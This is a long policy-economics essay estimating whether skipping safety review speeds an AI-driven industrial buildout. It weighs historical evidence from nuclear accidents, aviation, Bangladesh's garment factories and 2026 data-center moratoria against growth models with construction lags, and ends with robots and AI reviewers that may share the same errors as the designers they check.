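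The energy analyst Charles Komanoff calculated in 1981 that the cost of a kilowatt of capacity, after inflation, rose by 142% for nuclear plants and 68% for coal plants between 1971 and 1978. Relative to coal, the cost of nuclear plants therefore rose by 44% (2.42/1.68) before the accident. This may understate the increase specific to nuclear power, because coal plants also faced new rules. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) lists pollution controls among the reasons for coal plants' rising cost, along with inflation, interest rates and slower construction.

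*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020), the most detailed study of reactor costs, found that later plants of a given design cost more than the first, although builders expect costs to fall with practice. More than half of the cost increase from 1976 to 1987 came from "soft" factors outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, the heavy shell around a reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explain only part of that increase.

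These results don't show how much the accident added to costs, since the period from 1976 to 1987 includes years before and after it. Regulation can also raise soft costs indirectly. If a crew has to tear out and reinstall pipes to meet a new rule, much of the expense is for engineers and supervisors.

The effect of the Three Mile Island accident is clearest at plants then under construction. A Long Island utility finished the Shoreham plant for about $6 billion, but rules adopted after the accident required a workable evacuation plan, and the county refused to take part in one. The plant never ran commercially. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that American states with more pro-environmental politics had higher construction costs for nuclear plants but not for coal plants. This is suggestive evidence that opposition raises costs, though those states could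 also differ in wages or geology.

Three Mile Island probably caused very little of the fall in reactor orders and a larger but unknown share of the later delays and cancellations. Attributing the whole difference between the 1960s and the 1980s to the accident would greatly exaggerate its effect.

### Chernobyl

Cross-country studies find a larger effect from the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. *Measuring the impact of nuclear accidents on energy policy* (Csereklyei, 2014) examined the reactor capacity that 31 countries began building each year from 1965 to 2009. It found that Chernobyl reduced construction starts worldwide, but that Three Mile Island and a 1969 accident at Lucens in Switzerland did not.

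*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) compares the yearly change in the number of operating reactors before and after Chernobyl in each of the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant. On average, a country added 0.3 to 0.7 fewer reactors a year after the accident, depending on the statistical controls. The drop was 0.7 to 1.2 a year in the 15 countries that were democracies in 1985, and zero to 0.3 in the others.

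The timing is a reason for caution about attributing the whole slowdown to Chernobyl. Makarin and colleagues found that growth in the number of reactors dropped immediately after the accident, but a reactor usually takes five years or more to build, so fewer starts in 1986 could not have reduced openings in 1987. Delays at half-built plants could have, and an earlier version of the paper, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, attributes the slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies. The collapse in orders during the 1970s was another cause. American utilities ordered no reactors between 1978 and Chernobyl, so the American total would have levelled off around 1990 even without the accident.

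The study also has no comparison group unaffected by Chernobyl, so its estimate may include the effects of anything else that changed in the mid-1980s, such as the collapse in oil prices. Csereklyei's measure is better for this purpose because construction starts reflect decisions at the time people make them.

Makarin and colleagues have more convincing evidence on who used the accident to oppose nuclear power. British members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions gave many more anti-nuclear speeches after Chernobyl than other members did, but no more speeches about health or clean air. In the US Congress, donations from fossil fuel companies were associated with votes against nuclear power only after the accident. Anyone estimating later delays should therefore ask which rivals would profit from a slowdown.

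In Italy, the Chernobyl accident and the political reaction to it ended the nuclear power industry. Almost 80% of voters sided against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and the government then closed the country's plants. Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls this the most direct case of an accident ending nuclear power as a political option. *The "go-stop-go" of Italian civil nuclear programs* (2017) suggests that politicians may also have taken the chance to drop a programme that already faced insurmountable obstacles. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* argues more generally that the accident was one factor among several.

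### Deaths from the fossil fuels burned instead

A lasting slowdown can cause deaths, as Japan's reactor shutdowns did. Makarin and colleagues estimated that people lost 318 million years of life to air pollution, including 141 million in the United States, because 389 nuclear plants were never built. They used satellite data showing that the air in nearby cities became cleaner after a nuclear plant opened. They converted that improvement into about 816,000 years of life per plant and multiplied it by 389.

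The total is almost certainly too high. The 389 is a count of reactors, but the pollution estimate is for whole plants, which often have two or more reactors. The American figure of 141 million years of life over 38 years is also implausibly high. If each pollution death shortens a life by ten years, that is about 370,000 deaths a year, more than most estimates for all American air pollution. Makarin and colleagues warn against taking the numbers literally.

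*Chernobyl killed 4 million people*, a post on the investor's blog Klement on Investing, gets its death toll by dividing the 318 million years of lost life by a lifespan of 80 years. That is the wrong conversion, because people who die from air pollution usually lose far fewer than 80 years. Assuming ten years lost per death would give 32 million deaths, which mainly shows how implausible the original total is.

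A rough alternative starts from a 2013 estimate by the climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen that nuclear power prevented about 1.8 million deaths from 1971 to 2009, over roughly 13,500 reactor-years. If the slowdown kept 389 reactors from being built, spread evenly over 38 years, the world lost about 7,400 reactor-years of operation. At the same rate per reactor-year, those reactors would have prevented about a million deaths. If Chernobyl caused only a quarter of the slowdown, it accounts for about 250,000 of those deaths. Estimates of the eventual deaths from Chernobyl's radiation range from about 4,000 to tens of thousands.

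The slowdown also kept old reactors running. Makarin and colleagues calculate that after Chernobyl, the predicted risk of incidents in democracies rose relative to other countries by about a quarter of the average risk. A rule that applies only to new plants can make the whole fleet more dangerous if owners respond by running their old ones longer.

### Rules can also speed up later building

New rules can save time by preventing the next accident. The 100 hypothetical sites have a 26% chance of at least one halt, which would last nearly eight months on average. Suppose a new design check adds one month to each project and cuts the added disaster risk per site from 0.5% to 0.1%. The chance of a halt falls to 6%, which saves about a month and a half on average, more than the month the check adds. If the original risk were only 0.05%, the same proportional cut would save less than a week.

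Aviation is the best-known example of an industry that grew as it became safer. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, calculated that about one passenger died for every 350,000 airline boardings worldwide from 1968 to 1977, compared with one for every 7.9 million from 2008 to 2017. Airlines now carry more than four billion passengers a year. At the old rate, more than 11,000 would die each year instead of about 500, and it is hard to believe so many people would still fly.

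Rules explain part of the improvement. After an airliner hit a mountain near Washington in December 1974, the FAA required large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, and such crashes became much rarer. Better engines, weather radar and training also helped, so Barnett's figures don't show how much growth any rule made possible.

Bangladesh is a closer parallel to a rushed buildout. On April 24, 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Its owner had added floors without proper permission, and managers had sent people back to work the day after cracks appeared. Unions and clothing brands then signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Independent engineers inspected about 1,600 factories and published the results. The brands had to stop buying from any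 factory that refused to make repairs. Within five years, factories had fixed about 85% of the faults found in the first inspections.

Bangladesh's garment exports grew 59%, from about $21.5 billion in the year to June 2013 to $34.1 billion six years later, so the agreement did not stop the industry. It may also have kept foreign buyers from leaving, as Disney had decided to do shortly before the collapse, after a deadly factory fire. But Vietnam's clothing exports roughly doubled over a similar period, and hundreds of smaller Bangladeshi factories closed, so the agreement may still have slowed growth somewhat.

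A randomized experiment gives better evidence on cost. The economist Laura Boudreau worked with a group of mostly North American brands, separate from the Accord, that enforced a Bangladeshi law on safety committees at a randomly chosen subset of 84 supplier factories. Safety improved slightly, and Boudreau found no sign that productivity suffered. However, the committees cost much less than rebuilding a factory. The Accord's inspections also did not cover boilers, and in 2017 a boiler explosion killed 13 people at a factory its engineers had inspected.

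Preventing repeat accidents does not always restore public consent. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear accidents, found that the yearly rate of costly accidents per reactor dropped significantly after Chernobyl. Construction in most democracies still did not recover. Airline customers, by contrast, wanted to fly and had few substitutes for long journeys.

### Data center moratoria in 2025 and 2026

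Opposition can grow without any disaster. Local governments across the United States have passed moratoria, which temporarily ban approving or building new data centers. Interconnected's *Fear of AI bubble could pop the bubble* reports that the newsletter's tracker rose from 55 active moratoria in April 2026 to 183 by late summer. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports more than 300 local moratoria by October. Some of that rise may come from different counting methods. For example, the National League of Cities also tracks proposed moratoria, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026).

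States also began restricting data centers in the summer. In July, New York imposed the first statewide moratorium on new data centers, covering those that need more than 50 megawatts (Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026)). It can last up to a year (ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026)). In October, Oregon stopped issuing air and water permits for data centers until July 2027. Maine's legislature passed a ban earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it because it did not exempt a project already under development (Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers*).

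The number of moratoria is a poor measure of delay. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that in September the firm found about 20 gigawatts of planned data centers in places with local restrictions but expected only 1.5 gigawatts to be delayed. By October, it expected delays at three projects totaling 2.3 of 21 gigawatts. Those three projects made up about 6% of the 38 gigawatts the firm then expected to open in 2027. Most of the other projects were already protected from the ban or would not need the blocked approval until after it expired. Charlotte's 150-day pause, for instance, does not affect existing projects.

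SemiAnalysis sells forecasts of rapid construction and has a reputation to protect, but it checks each project against its permits, which is a sound method. The firm also reported about 60 gigawatts under construction in October (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026, in *Datacenters 2027*).

Those low estimates leave out Texas, the largest American market. In August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of projects waiting to connect to the grid, which put about 1,800 of them on hold (TechSpot, *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*, 2026). BloombergNEF analysts said the pause put 20% of the American pipeline at risk of delay (Walton, *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk*, 2026). In September, the state's environmental agency also froze permits.

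Abbott's moratorium was brief, and some permitting continued during it. *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) describes a count by two advocacy groups of 35 permitting actions in the weeks after he ordered it. By mid-November, about eight weeks after the permit freeze began, the agency was issuing permits again (Foxhall, 2026, *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers*). But Abbott had lost re-election, and his successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new moratorium in January (Focal News, 2026, *Texas Resumes Data Center Permits After Abbott's Pause*). If it lasted until the legislative session ends on May 31, Texas would lose a little over four more months of approvals.

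The larger risk is to projects due in 2028, most of which have not started construction. According to a small newsletter (Sean, 2026, *SOX plunges 12.2% as midterm backlash hits AI chip demand timing*), the bank UBS put about 30% of that year's American additions at risk of a pause after the November elections. SemiAnalysis expects 62.2 gigawatts of additions in 2028, and 30% of that is about 19 gigawatts. If only 11% of those 19 gigawatts slipped, as with the local bans, about two gigawatts would be delayed. The amount could be much higher, because a developer can leave a county more easily than a state.

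### Did the projects move or die?

Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion* cites a Guardian count of 26 project cancellations in December 2025 and January 2026, compared with one in October. But a cancellation doesn't necessarily reduce total capacity, because the developer may build the same data center elsewhere.

Developers blocked in one place may be able to build elsewhere. Tilton (2026), in *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*, reports that most bans are in metropolitan areas, while about two-thirds of new facilities are going to rural ones. This doesn't prove that bans drove developers there, because rural land is also cheaper. To find out, a researcher would have to follow each developer from the cancelled site to the next one and record the months lost in between. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) reports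 that some governments now adopt restrictions before anyone proposes a project, so moving may become harder.

### How much of the opposition comes from skipped review

People mostly object to what data centers consume. Introl's *The $64 Billion Backlash*, a company blog post, reports that water came up in more than 40% of contested projects, followed by electricity use and prices, then noise. Charlotte's council worried about electricity and water prices. Texas asked developers about their tax breaks, power and water. New York is studying the grid, water, air quality and climate goals. None of these lists includes explosions or the deaths of construction workers.

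A fully reviewed data center would still use a lot of electricity, so most of this opposition would probably exist even if no checks had been skipped. Memphis is the most plausible exception, because xAI ran gas turbines there without permits and the city now has a moratorium while it writes permanent rules. Even there, the draft law covers electricity, water, cooling equipment and backup generators, according to *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026).

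Missing review matters more indirectly. Moratoria often give officials time to write rules, according to Data Center Watch. Many counties had no rules for a building that uses as much power as a city, so developers there had no required check to skip, and residents wanted one added. Earlier review might have calmed some residents, though public hearings can also give opponents a place to organize.

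The opposition now has broad support. Voters decided 47 local ballot measures on data centers by November 4, 2026, and 46 of the results favoured tighter controls. That is a remarkable record, even though places that vote on the question are probably more hostile to data centers than average.

### A rule for adding a lasting slowdown

An estimate should include a lasting slowdown only if the accident would change a rule, a design or people's willingness to accept new sites. The expected loss is the chance of such a change multiplied by the fall in new building it would cause. The table gives starting ranges for that fall. The middle row is a judgement, because nobody has isolated the effect of Three Mile Island.

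| What follows the accident | Fall in new building | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Local opposition, while demand is strong and other sites are available | 0–10% | American data centers in 2026 |
| New national rules that builders can meet | 5–30% | Three Mile Island, after allowing for other causes |
| Voters or leaders reject the technology | 50–100% | Italy after Chernobyl |

If a burst ammonia tank has a 30% chance of leading to new national rules that cut the number of sites started each year by 20%, the expected fall is 6%. The estimator should also state how long the fall would last. Builders may return to their earlier pace within a year or two of a new tank standard, once they have redesigned the tank. But a slowdown can last decades, as in Italy, which has had no nuclear power plants running since 1990. The estimator should then subtract any delay that the new rules avoid by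 preventing accidents.

The main uncertainty is how much nuclear construction would have slowed without the Three Mile Island accident. American utilities in 1979 faced weak demand and expensive loans, so many had good reasons to stop building anyway. A buildout that doubles every year would have eager buyers and plenty of money, like data centers in 2026. This suggests that an accident would slow it less, but the data center evidence covers less than two years, and no data center disaster has yet killed people living nearby.

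## Convert accidents and halts into a change in the timeline

Skipping review finishes a programme sooner only if it saves more time than the resulting halts take. In the hypothetical buildout of 100 sites, skipping review saves 12 months but adds a 0.5% risk of disaster at each site, which gives a 39% chance of at least one disaster. If a disaster stopped all work for six months, the expected delay would be 0.394 × 6, or about 2.4 months, and the builders would still finish more than nine months earlier on average. The halt would have to last about 30 months to cancel the saving.

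The estimate for a burst ammonia tank was a 26% chance of a halt, which might last three, seven or 20 months. The average loss is two months, but a halt has a 20% chance of lasting 20 months. There is therefore about a 5% chance (26% × 20%) that the builders finish eight months behind a programme that did the review.

The saving also shrinks if other delays overlap with the review. The Federation of American Scientists' *Barriers to Building* says slow grid connections, siting, local restrictions and supply shortages hold back American clean energy. Large transmission lines often take seven to 15 years from first plans to operation. Suppose each of the 100 sites needs ten months to get a grid connection, and the owner can apply on the day the 12-month review begins. Skipping the review then saves only two months, which is less than the expected loss of 2.4 months.

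### If the first disaster leads to a fix

At 1,000 sites with the same added risk, the expected number of disasters is five. If each one stopped all work for six months and nobody learned anything, the halts would add 30 months of delay, more than the 12 months saved.

It is unlikely that nobody would learn anything. After the Liberty ships cracked, for example, the yards changed both new ships and old ones. Let N be the expected number of disasters without learning, P the chance of at least one, and r the share of the added risk that remains after the first disaster. The expected number of disasters is then:

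P + r × (N − P)

The table uses this formula and assumes that every disaster causes a six-month halt everywhere.

| Sites | Months lost if nothing is learned | If the fix removes 80% of the added risk | If the fix removes all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 10.8 | 6.0 |

Learning from a first disaster hardly matters at 100 sites, because a second is unlikely anyway. At 1,000 sites, it determines whether skipping review saves time overall. Skipping review breaks even on time at that scale if the fix made after the first disaster removes about 75% of the added risk. A fix that removes only half would still leave about 18 months of halts.

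The formula assumes that the fix reaches every site before work resumes. This is realistic for a new valve setting, but replacing 1,000 tanks could take much longer than six months. The formula also assumes that the disasters have a common remedy. If one site has a bad weld and the next has a flooded foundation, fixing the weld problem does little about the flooding.

### How fast an economy of factories could grow

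In a programme with a fixed number of sites, a six-month halt causes a six-month delay. If the sites make parts for more sites, the programme also loses everything those parts would have gone on to produce. Estimating that loss requires a growth rate.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. For example, an economy might have one kind of plant. The plants are worth $100 million and make $200 million of goods a year. They use up $100 million of those goods as materials and $20 million to replace worn-out equipment. The remaining $80 million goes into new plants, so the economy grows at a rate of 80 ÷ 100, or 0.8 a year.

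The real calculation does this for 398 industries that buy from each other. Machinery makers need steel and steelmakers need machinery, so neither can grow for long without the other. One mix of industries allows all of them to grow at the same rate, and this rate is the maximum. In that mix, construction makes up 19.5% of output, compared with 4.7% in today's economy, and machinery makes up 17.1%, compared with 1.1%.

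If robots cost $30,000 each and plants run day and night except for maintenance, the growth rate is 0.79 a year before accounting for construction lags. Growth is continuous, so the doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.693) divided by the growth rate, which gives 0.88 years, or about ten and a half months.

This rate is an upper limit, since people would consume some of the output. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months.

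### What a construction lag costs

The one-plant economy also shows how much a construction lag slows growth. Suppose new plants take L years to start producing. The goods that builders commit today become working capital L years from now, when the existing stock will be larger by a factor of e^(gL), where g is the growth rate and e is about 2.718. The same goods therefore add a smaller percentage to the stock. If k is the growth rate without a lag, then:

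g = k ÷ e^(gL)

Because g appears on both sides of the equation, one has to guess its value, calculate the result and repeat until the two match. With k at 0.8 and a lag of one year, g is 0.49.

Binder solves the same kind of problem for the whole economy, with one lag for structures and another for equipment and other goods. The growth rates below are from his table, for an equipment lag of 0.1 years. The doubling times are 0.693 divided by those rates.

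| Structure lag | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.92 years |
| 3 months | 0.70 | 0.99 years |
| 6 months | 0.66 | 1.05 years |
| 1 year | 0.59 | 1.17 years |
| 2 years | 0.48 | 1.44 years |

Cutting the structure lag from one year to three months shortens the doubling time from 1.17 to 0.99 years. After five years, the economy would be about 33 times its original size instead of about 19 times.

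The lag in this table is the average time that materials wait, which is about half the construction time. At a site that takes six months to build, the first steel waits six months and the last waits almost no time, so the lag is three months. A two-year build has a one-year lag. Entering the full construction time as the lag would make the effect of delay look about twice as large as it is.

Lags cause longer delays at the start, while the economy still has too few machine makers and steelworks. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this transition, using energy production as a proxy for the size of the economy. If the economy saves half its output, energy production first doubles after 2.6 years with no lag, 4.3 years with an average lag of six months, and 5.8 years with a lag of one year. Each additional six months of lag delays the first doubling by about a year and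 a half. This is the best argument in the series for cutting any review that leaves materials waiting.

### Waiting and idling

Many reviews take place before anyone has ordered steel for the factory, so they delay only the plans and leave no materials waiting. The steel goes to projects that passed review earlier, and reviewers can study next year's factories while crews build this year's. Skipping such a review brings the first factories forward by up to 12 months, but the economy then grows no faster than it would have with the review.

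When a review takes place matters more than how long it lasts, because the same delay does more harm once materials are on site. If an inspector stops work for two months when half the materials are in place, the average wait rises by one month. If a factory building stands finished for nine months before an inspector lets the owner install machinery, the structure lag rises from three months to a year, and growth falls from 0.70 to 0.59. Growth falls further if a finished plant waits nine months for an operating licence, because its machines sit idle too. Binder's table implies a rate below 0.54.

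Millar, Oliner and Sichel (2012), in *Time-to-Plan Lags for Commercial Construction Projects*, found that American commercial projects spend about 17 months on average in planning before construction, or more than 28 months when weighted by cost. Regulation helps explain why some projects take longer than others. But planning also includes design and finance, so skipping review would not save all of that time.

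Despite these long planning times, builders can respond quickly if they have projects ready to start. Glancy, Kurtzman and Loewenstein (2024), in *Shovel Ready Projects and Commercial Construction Activity's Long and Variable Lags*, compared American cities and found that the supply of buildings responds more strongly to demand where more projects are ready to build. This supports doing reviews in advance, though an office block is much simpler to plan than a chemical plant.

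A fast-growing economy would need a very large stock of reviewed projects. At a growth rate of 0.70, crews would start about twice as many sites next year as this year, so with a 12-month review, reviewers would have to take on two projects for every one that crews are starting now. Glancy and colleagues found that nearly half of the projects in planning never go ahead, which could raise the ratio to almost four to one.

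Early review also has a drawback that the growth model leaves out. If machines improve quickly, a plan approved a year ago may be out of date when construction starts. The owner must then build the older design or send the new one back to the reviewers. Early review works best for parts that change slowly, such as the site, the foundations and a standard tank.

A halt is usually more harmful than a review of the same length because it idles capital that is already built. By the figures in Binder's table, adding three months to the structure lag cuts growth from 0.70 to 0.66, or about 2% of the growth rate per added month. Stopping the whole economy for one month after every 12 months of work would cut the growth rate by almost 8%. A month of halt therefore reduces growth about four times as much as a month added to the construction of every building.

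Some halts delay new projects but leave finished plants running. A seven-month freeze on approvals, like China's after the Wenzhou crash, may therefore slow a growing economy less than losing electricity for two months would.

### When halts keep happening

Binder's series does not model accidents, so the results for halts are illustrative arithmetic based on his growth rates, not his findings.

Let λ be the number of halts per year of running, meaning a year in which the economy is actually working. Let D be the average length of a halt in years. Each year of running brings growth of g but takes up 1 + λD years on the calendar. The average growth rate is therefore:

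g ÷ (1 + λD)

Suppose skipping review raises growth from 0.59 to 0.70. Halts cancel this gain when 0.70 ÷ (1 + λD) equals 0.59, which happens when λD is about 0.19, or an average of 2.2 months of halts per year of running. One six-month halt every 2.7 years of running would be enough, as would one 20-month halt every nine years.

The threshold is slightly lower if idle capital decays. Equipment typically loses 10% to 20% of its value each year and structures 2% to 4%, according to the government data that Binder uses. If a stopped economy loses 9% of its capital a year, a rough average, the threshold is 1.9 months of halts. But this probably overstates the effect, since machines with moving parts wear less when they are off, and part of the measured loss is obsolescence.

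An economy that reinvests less is also easier to set back. Its capital grows more slowly, so it loses less by waiting for review and gains less by skipping it. Treating the whole economy as a single plant that reinvests half its output gives a threshold of about 1.5 months.

These thresholds assume that a halt stops everything. If it stops only one industry, the loss depends on whether the others can keep running without it. Binder, who posts as djbinder, told a reader that an economy can compensate for long lead times in one sector by raising that sector's production. Similarly, if valve factories stood idle for two months in every 12, builders could build a fifth more factories and stockpile valves for the idle months. Electricity is much harder to store, so a halt at power plants could stop nearly every other industry within hours.

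The formula also treats λ as constant, which understates the slowdown in an economy that keeps adding sites. If each site has an added risk of 0.5% a year, 100 sites have an expected 0.5 disasters a year and 1,600 sites have eight. If every disaster stopped all the sites for six months, average growth would be 0.56 at 100 sites, 0.35 at 400 and 0.14 at 1,600. The economy would never add more than about 280 sites a year, however large it became, so its growth would no longer be exponential.

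A real economy probably wouldn't follow that path for long. With 1,600 sites, it would spend four years stopped for every year running, and people would either make the sites much safer or refuse to stop them all after each disaster. To keep λ constant, engineers would have to halve the yearly risk per site every time the number of sites doubled. An estimator who expects fast growth and a steady number of halts should explain which of these changes will happen.

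### One halt or many

A single halt delays growth without changing its later rate. If an economy growing at 0.70 stops for six months and then resumes at that rate, it will reach each later size six months late, and at every later date it will be about 30% smaller than it would otherwise have been.

The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* contains a similar result about investment. Total output doubles in about five years if investors put 13% of GDP into an automated sector each year, and in about 12 years if they put in only 0.1%. The long-run growth rate is the same in both cases, so a very large cut in investment causes a one-time delay of about seven years.

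A one-time shift in the timeline can still decide a race. Binder points out that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. But recurring halts slow the growth rate, so the gap they create keeps widening.

The table compares an economy that skips review with one that conducts it. In the first row, both grow at 0.70, and skipping review only makes the start earlier.

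| What skipping review gains | One six-month halt | A six-month halt after every four years of running |
|---|---|---|
| A start 12 months earlier | Stays six months ahead | Falls behind after about eight years |
| Growth of 0.70 instead of 0.59 | Pulls ahead after about three years | Stays ahead on average, with growth of 0.62 |

The first row applies if all the skipped reviews would have taken place before anyone committed materials. Builders then gain a fixed head start, which even infrequent halts eventually use up. The second row applies if the reviews would have left buildings standing unfinished. Skipping them then speeds up growth, and a single halt sets builders back less than the faster growth moves them ahead, unless the halt is very long. After a 20-month halt, the economy that skipped review would take more than ten years to pull ahead.

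A lasting slowdown lowers the growth rate for as long as it continues. Suppose new rules cut the number of sites started each year by 20% for two years. The economy would lose roughly 20% of two years' growth, a delay of about five months. If a disaster has a 30% chance of leading to such rules, the expected delay is about a month and a half. If the cut were permanent, growth would fall from 0.70 to about 0.56, which is worse than the 0.59 with review.

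### Common errors

Only the extra halts caused by skipping review should be counted against the time it saves, but people often count all halts by mistake. Suppose each site has a 0.8% chance of a disaster without review and a 0.3% chance with it, and every disaster causes a six-month halt. Across 100 sites, the expected delay is 4.8 months without review and 1.8 months with it. Skipping review therefore adds three months of expected delay, which should be compared with the 12 months saved.

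Another is to assume that every accident stops every site. The estimate for the 100 sites included about six additional deaths from ordinary accidents. If each one closed all the sites for a week, the programme would lose six weeks. If each closed only the site where it happened, the loss would be six site-weeks out of 5,200, equivalent to less than half a day for the whole programme. The second assumption is usually much closer to the truth.

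The number of deaths is also a poor measure of delay. If a disaster kills 50 of the 200,000 workers, the programme loses 0.025% of its labour, equal to about two hours of a year's work. Counting only lost labour would therefore understate the disaster's effect on the timeline. But the deadliest disasters do not necessarily cause the longest halts, as the South Korean battery fires showed.

The months saved and the deaths should therefore appear as separate results. In the middle estimates for the 100 sites, skipping review saves about ten months after allowing for halts and kills about 31 people, six in ordinary accidents and 25 in disasters. Neither estimate includes disease from pollution.

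## Adjust the estimate for robots, AI reviewers and rival countries

The estimate so far is based on war plants, dams and reactors that were built by people and, if reviewed at all, reviewed by people. In the fast-growth scenarios, robots do most of the building, AI could do much of the review, and countries compete to grow fastest. Robots change workers' exposure to hazards. AI reviewers change both how much time skipping review saves and how much risk it adds, and competition changes how long people are willing to stop after an accident.

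### Robots remove workers but not neighbours

If robots do 90% of the work at the 100 hypothetical sites, exposure falls from 200,000 worker-years to 20,000, and the middle estimate of additional deaths from ordinary accidents falls from about six to less than one. The drop would be smaller if robots took the safe, repetitive jobs first and left people to free jammed machines. If the remaining work were three times as dangerous as average, there would be about two additional deaths.

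Disasters need a separate adjustment because a burst ammonia tank also kills people outside the site. Suppose 20 of the 50 people it would have killed were workers. Removing 90% of the workers still leaves 32 deaths, so the expected toll from disasters falls only from 25 to 16. Pollution hardly changes. The turbines at Southaven emit the same amount of nitrogen oxides whether people or robots maintain them, and an automated factory takes at least as much water from the river and electricity from the grid as one with a human crew.

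Robots make it easier to build far from people, because a plant with few workers does not have to be near a town. Planners could put the most dangerous plants where an explosion would hit almost nobody. But builders who skip siting review may choose the cheapest land with a grid connection. Robots also remove one cause of halts, which is workers refusing to work after an accident, as more than 300 sailors did after the Port Chicago explosion. But residents have little reason to put up with a plant that employs nobody.

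The added risk per site could also rise because builders in a fast-growing economy want cheap, disposable infrastructure, as Forethought's interview with Binder discusses. If investments return 70% a year, output five years from now is worth about 3% as much as the same output today, so a plant that lasts five years provides about 97% of the value of one that lasts forever. Builders then have little reason to pay for thicker steel. A five-year tank can be safe if its owner scraps it on time, but crews at Hanford used "temporary" tanks for decades. The estimate should assume a higher risk if no outsider can enforce the retirement date.

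### The phase when AI directs people

In their note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar expect that before robots take over manual work, human workers will wear cameras and microphones while an AI advises each of them in real time. They guess that output could rise about tenfold, because each worker would produce twice as much, better management would triple output, and twice as many people would do manual work.

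Doubling the number of manual workers doubles the exposure to accidents. If half of them were new to the work, the accident rate would also rise by about 25% on the earlier assumptions, so yearly deaths would be 2.5 times as high. But with ten times the output, deaths per factory would fall by three-quarters. For a fixed programme of 100 sites with normal inspection, expected deaths would drop from 18 to about five. If planners used the extra capacity to build ten times as many sites, deaths would rise to about 46.

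The AI's instructions could push the accident rate either way. If a camera showed that an electrician had no protective suit, the AI could refuse to start the test, which nobody did for the tester in Belgium. An AI set to maximize output could impose a pace that people cannot keep up. Reveal, an American investigative news outlet, reported in 2020 that Amazon's warehouses with robots had about 50% more serious injuries per worker than its other warehouses. The two kinds of warehouse may have differed in other ways, so this is only suggestive. An estimator should find out what the AI is set to maximize and whether anyone outside the company can see the recordings.

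### How much time AI reviewers save

AI could speed up review instead of eliminating it, and regulators have begun to use it. Basia Sall, deputy chief AI officer at the NRC, says AI is cutting months off nuclear licensing reviews (Graham 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). Among builders, the reactor company NuScale has adopted AI tools to cut engineering research time by 80% (Scott 2026, *NuScale Power Deploys Nuclear-Specific AI Tools*).

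Both figures come from organizations that want to look fast. The NRC is also under a presidential order to speed up licensing, so AI may not account for all of the months saved. Engineering research is also only one part of preparing an application.

Neither figure measures errors, which matter just as much. Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory found in 2024 that many AI models answered yes-or-no questions about environmental impact statements better than problem-solving questions. Models have improved a lot since then, so the finding is a better guide to what to test than to current error rates.

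Suppose the 12-month review at the hypothetical sites has seven months of desk work, then five months of tests and surveys. If AI cuts the desk work by 80%, to 1.4 months, the whole review takes 6.4 months. Skipping it then saves 6.4 months instead of 12. The expected loss from halts was about two months, so the net gain from skipping review falls from ten months to a little over four. Even an AI that did the desk work instantly would leave the five months of tests and surveys.

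### Tests that need physical time

Engineers usually judge the strength of concrete by crushing samples 28 days after pouring. Testing at seven days or heating the samples can give an earlier answer, but the reactions that harden concrete still take time. Metal fatigue tests are also slow, because loading a part ten million times takes nearly 12 days at ten cycles a second and nearly four months at one. Running the machine faster can heat the metal and spoil the result. Adding machines allows more samples to be tested at once but doesn't shorten any single test. A 10,000-hour test of how steel slowly stretches at high temperature takes almost 14 months.

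Site surveys depend on the seasons. A biologist who misses the spring migration has to wait until the next one, and a hydrologist has to measure groundwater in both wet and dry seasons. AI could help by planning the surveys earlier or by predicting results from fewer samples. Such predictions are weakest for new materials and unusual sites, where testing is most valuable.

Much of this time matters less in a standardized buildout, because one fatigue test can cover 1,000 identical pumps. The NRC's October 2026 rule similarly lets applicants reuse data from government demonstration reactors, but they must identify differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, and the agency still evaluates each commercial project independently (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026)). Soil, groundwater and nesting birds differ from place to place, so by the thousandth copy of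 a plant, most of the remaining physical time goes to studying the site. Builders can avoid most of that delay by surveying sites in advance.

### When the designer and the reviewer make the same mistake

Suppose a set of AI-made designs contains 100 dangerous flaws and an AI reviewer misses one in ten. Ten flaws remain, and a second, independent reviewer of the same quality would leave only one. Now suppose the designer and reviewers are copies of the same model, and ten of the 100 flaws come from an error they share, perhaps about how a certain steel behaves in the cold. No reviewer will find those ten, so one reviewer leaves 19 flaws, two leave about 11, and 100 leave ten.

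People share mistakes too. The brittle steel in the Liberty ships met the standards every inspector used. But a few AI models could do most of the design and review in a buildout, which would spread a single mistake much more widely.

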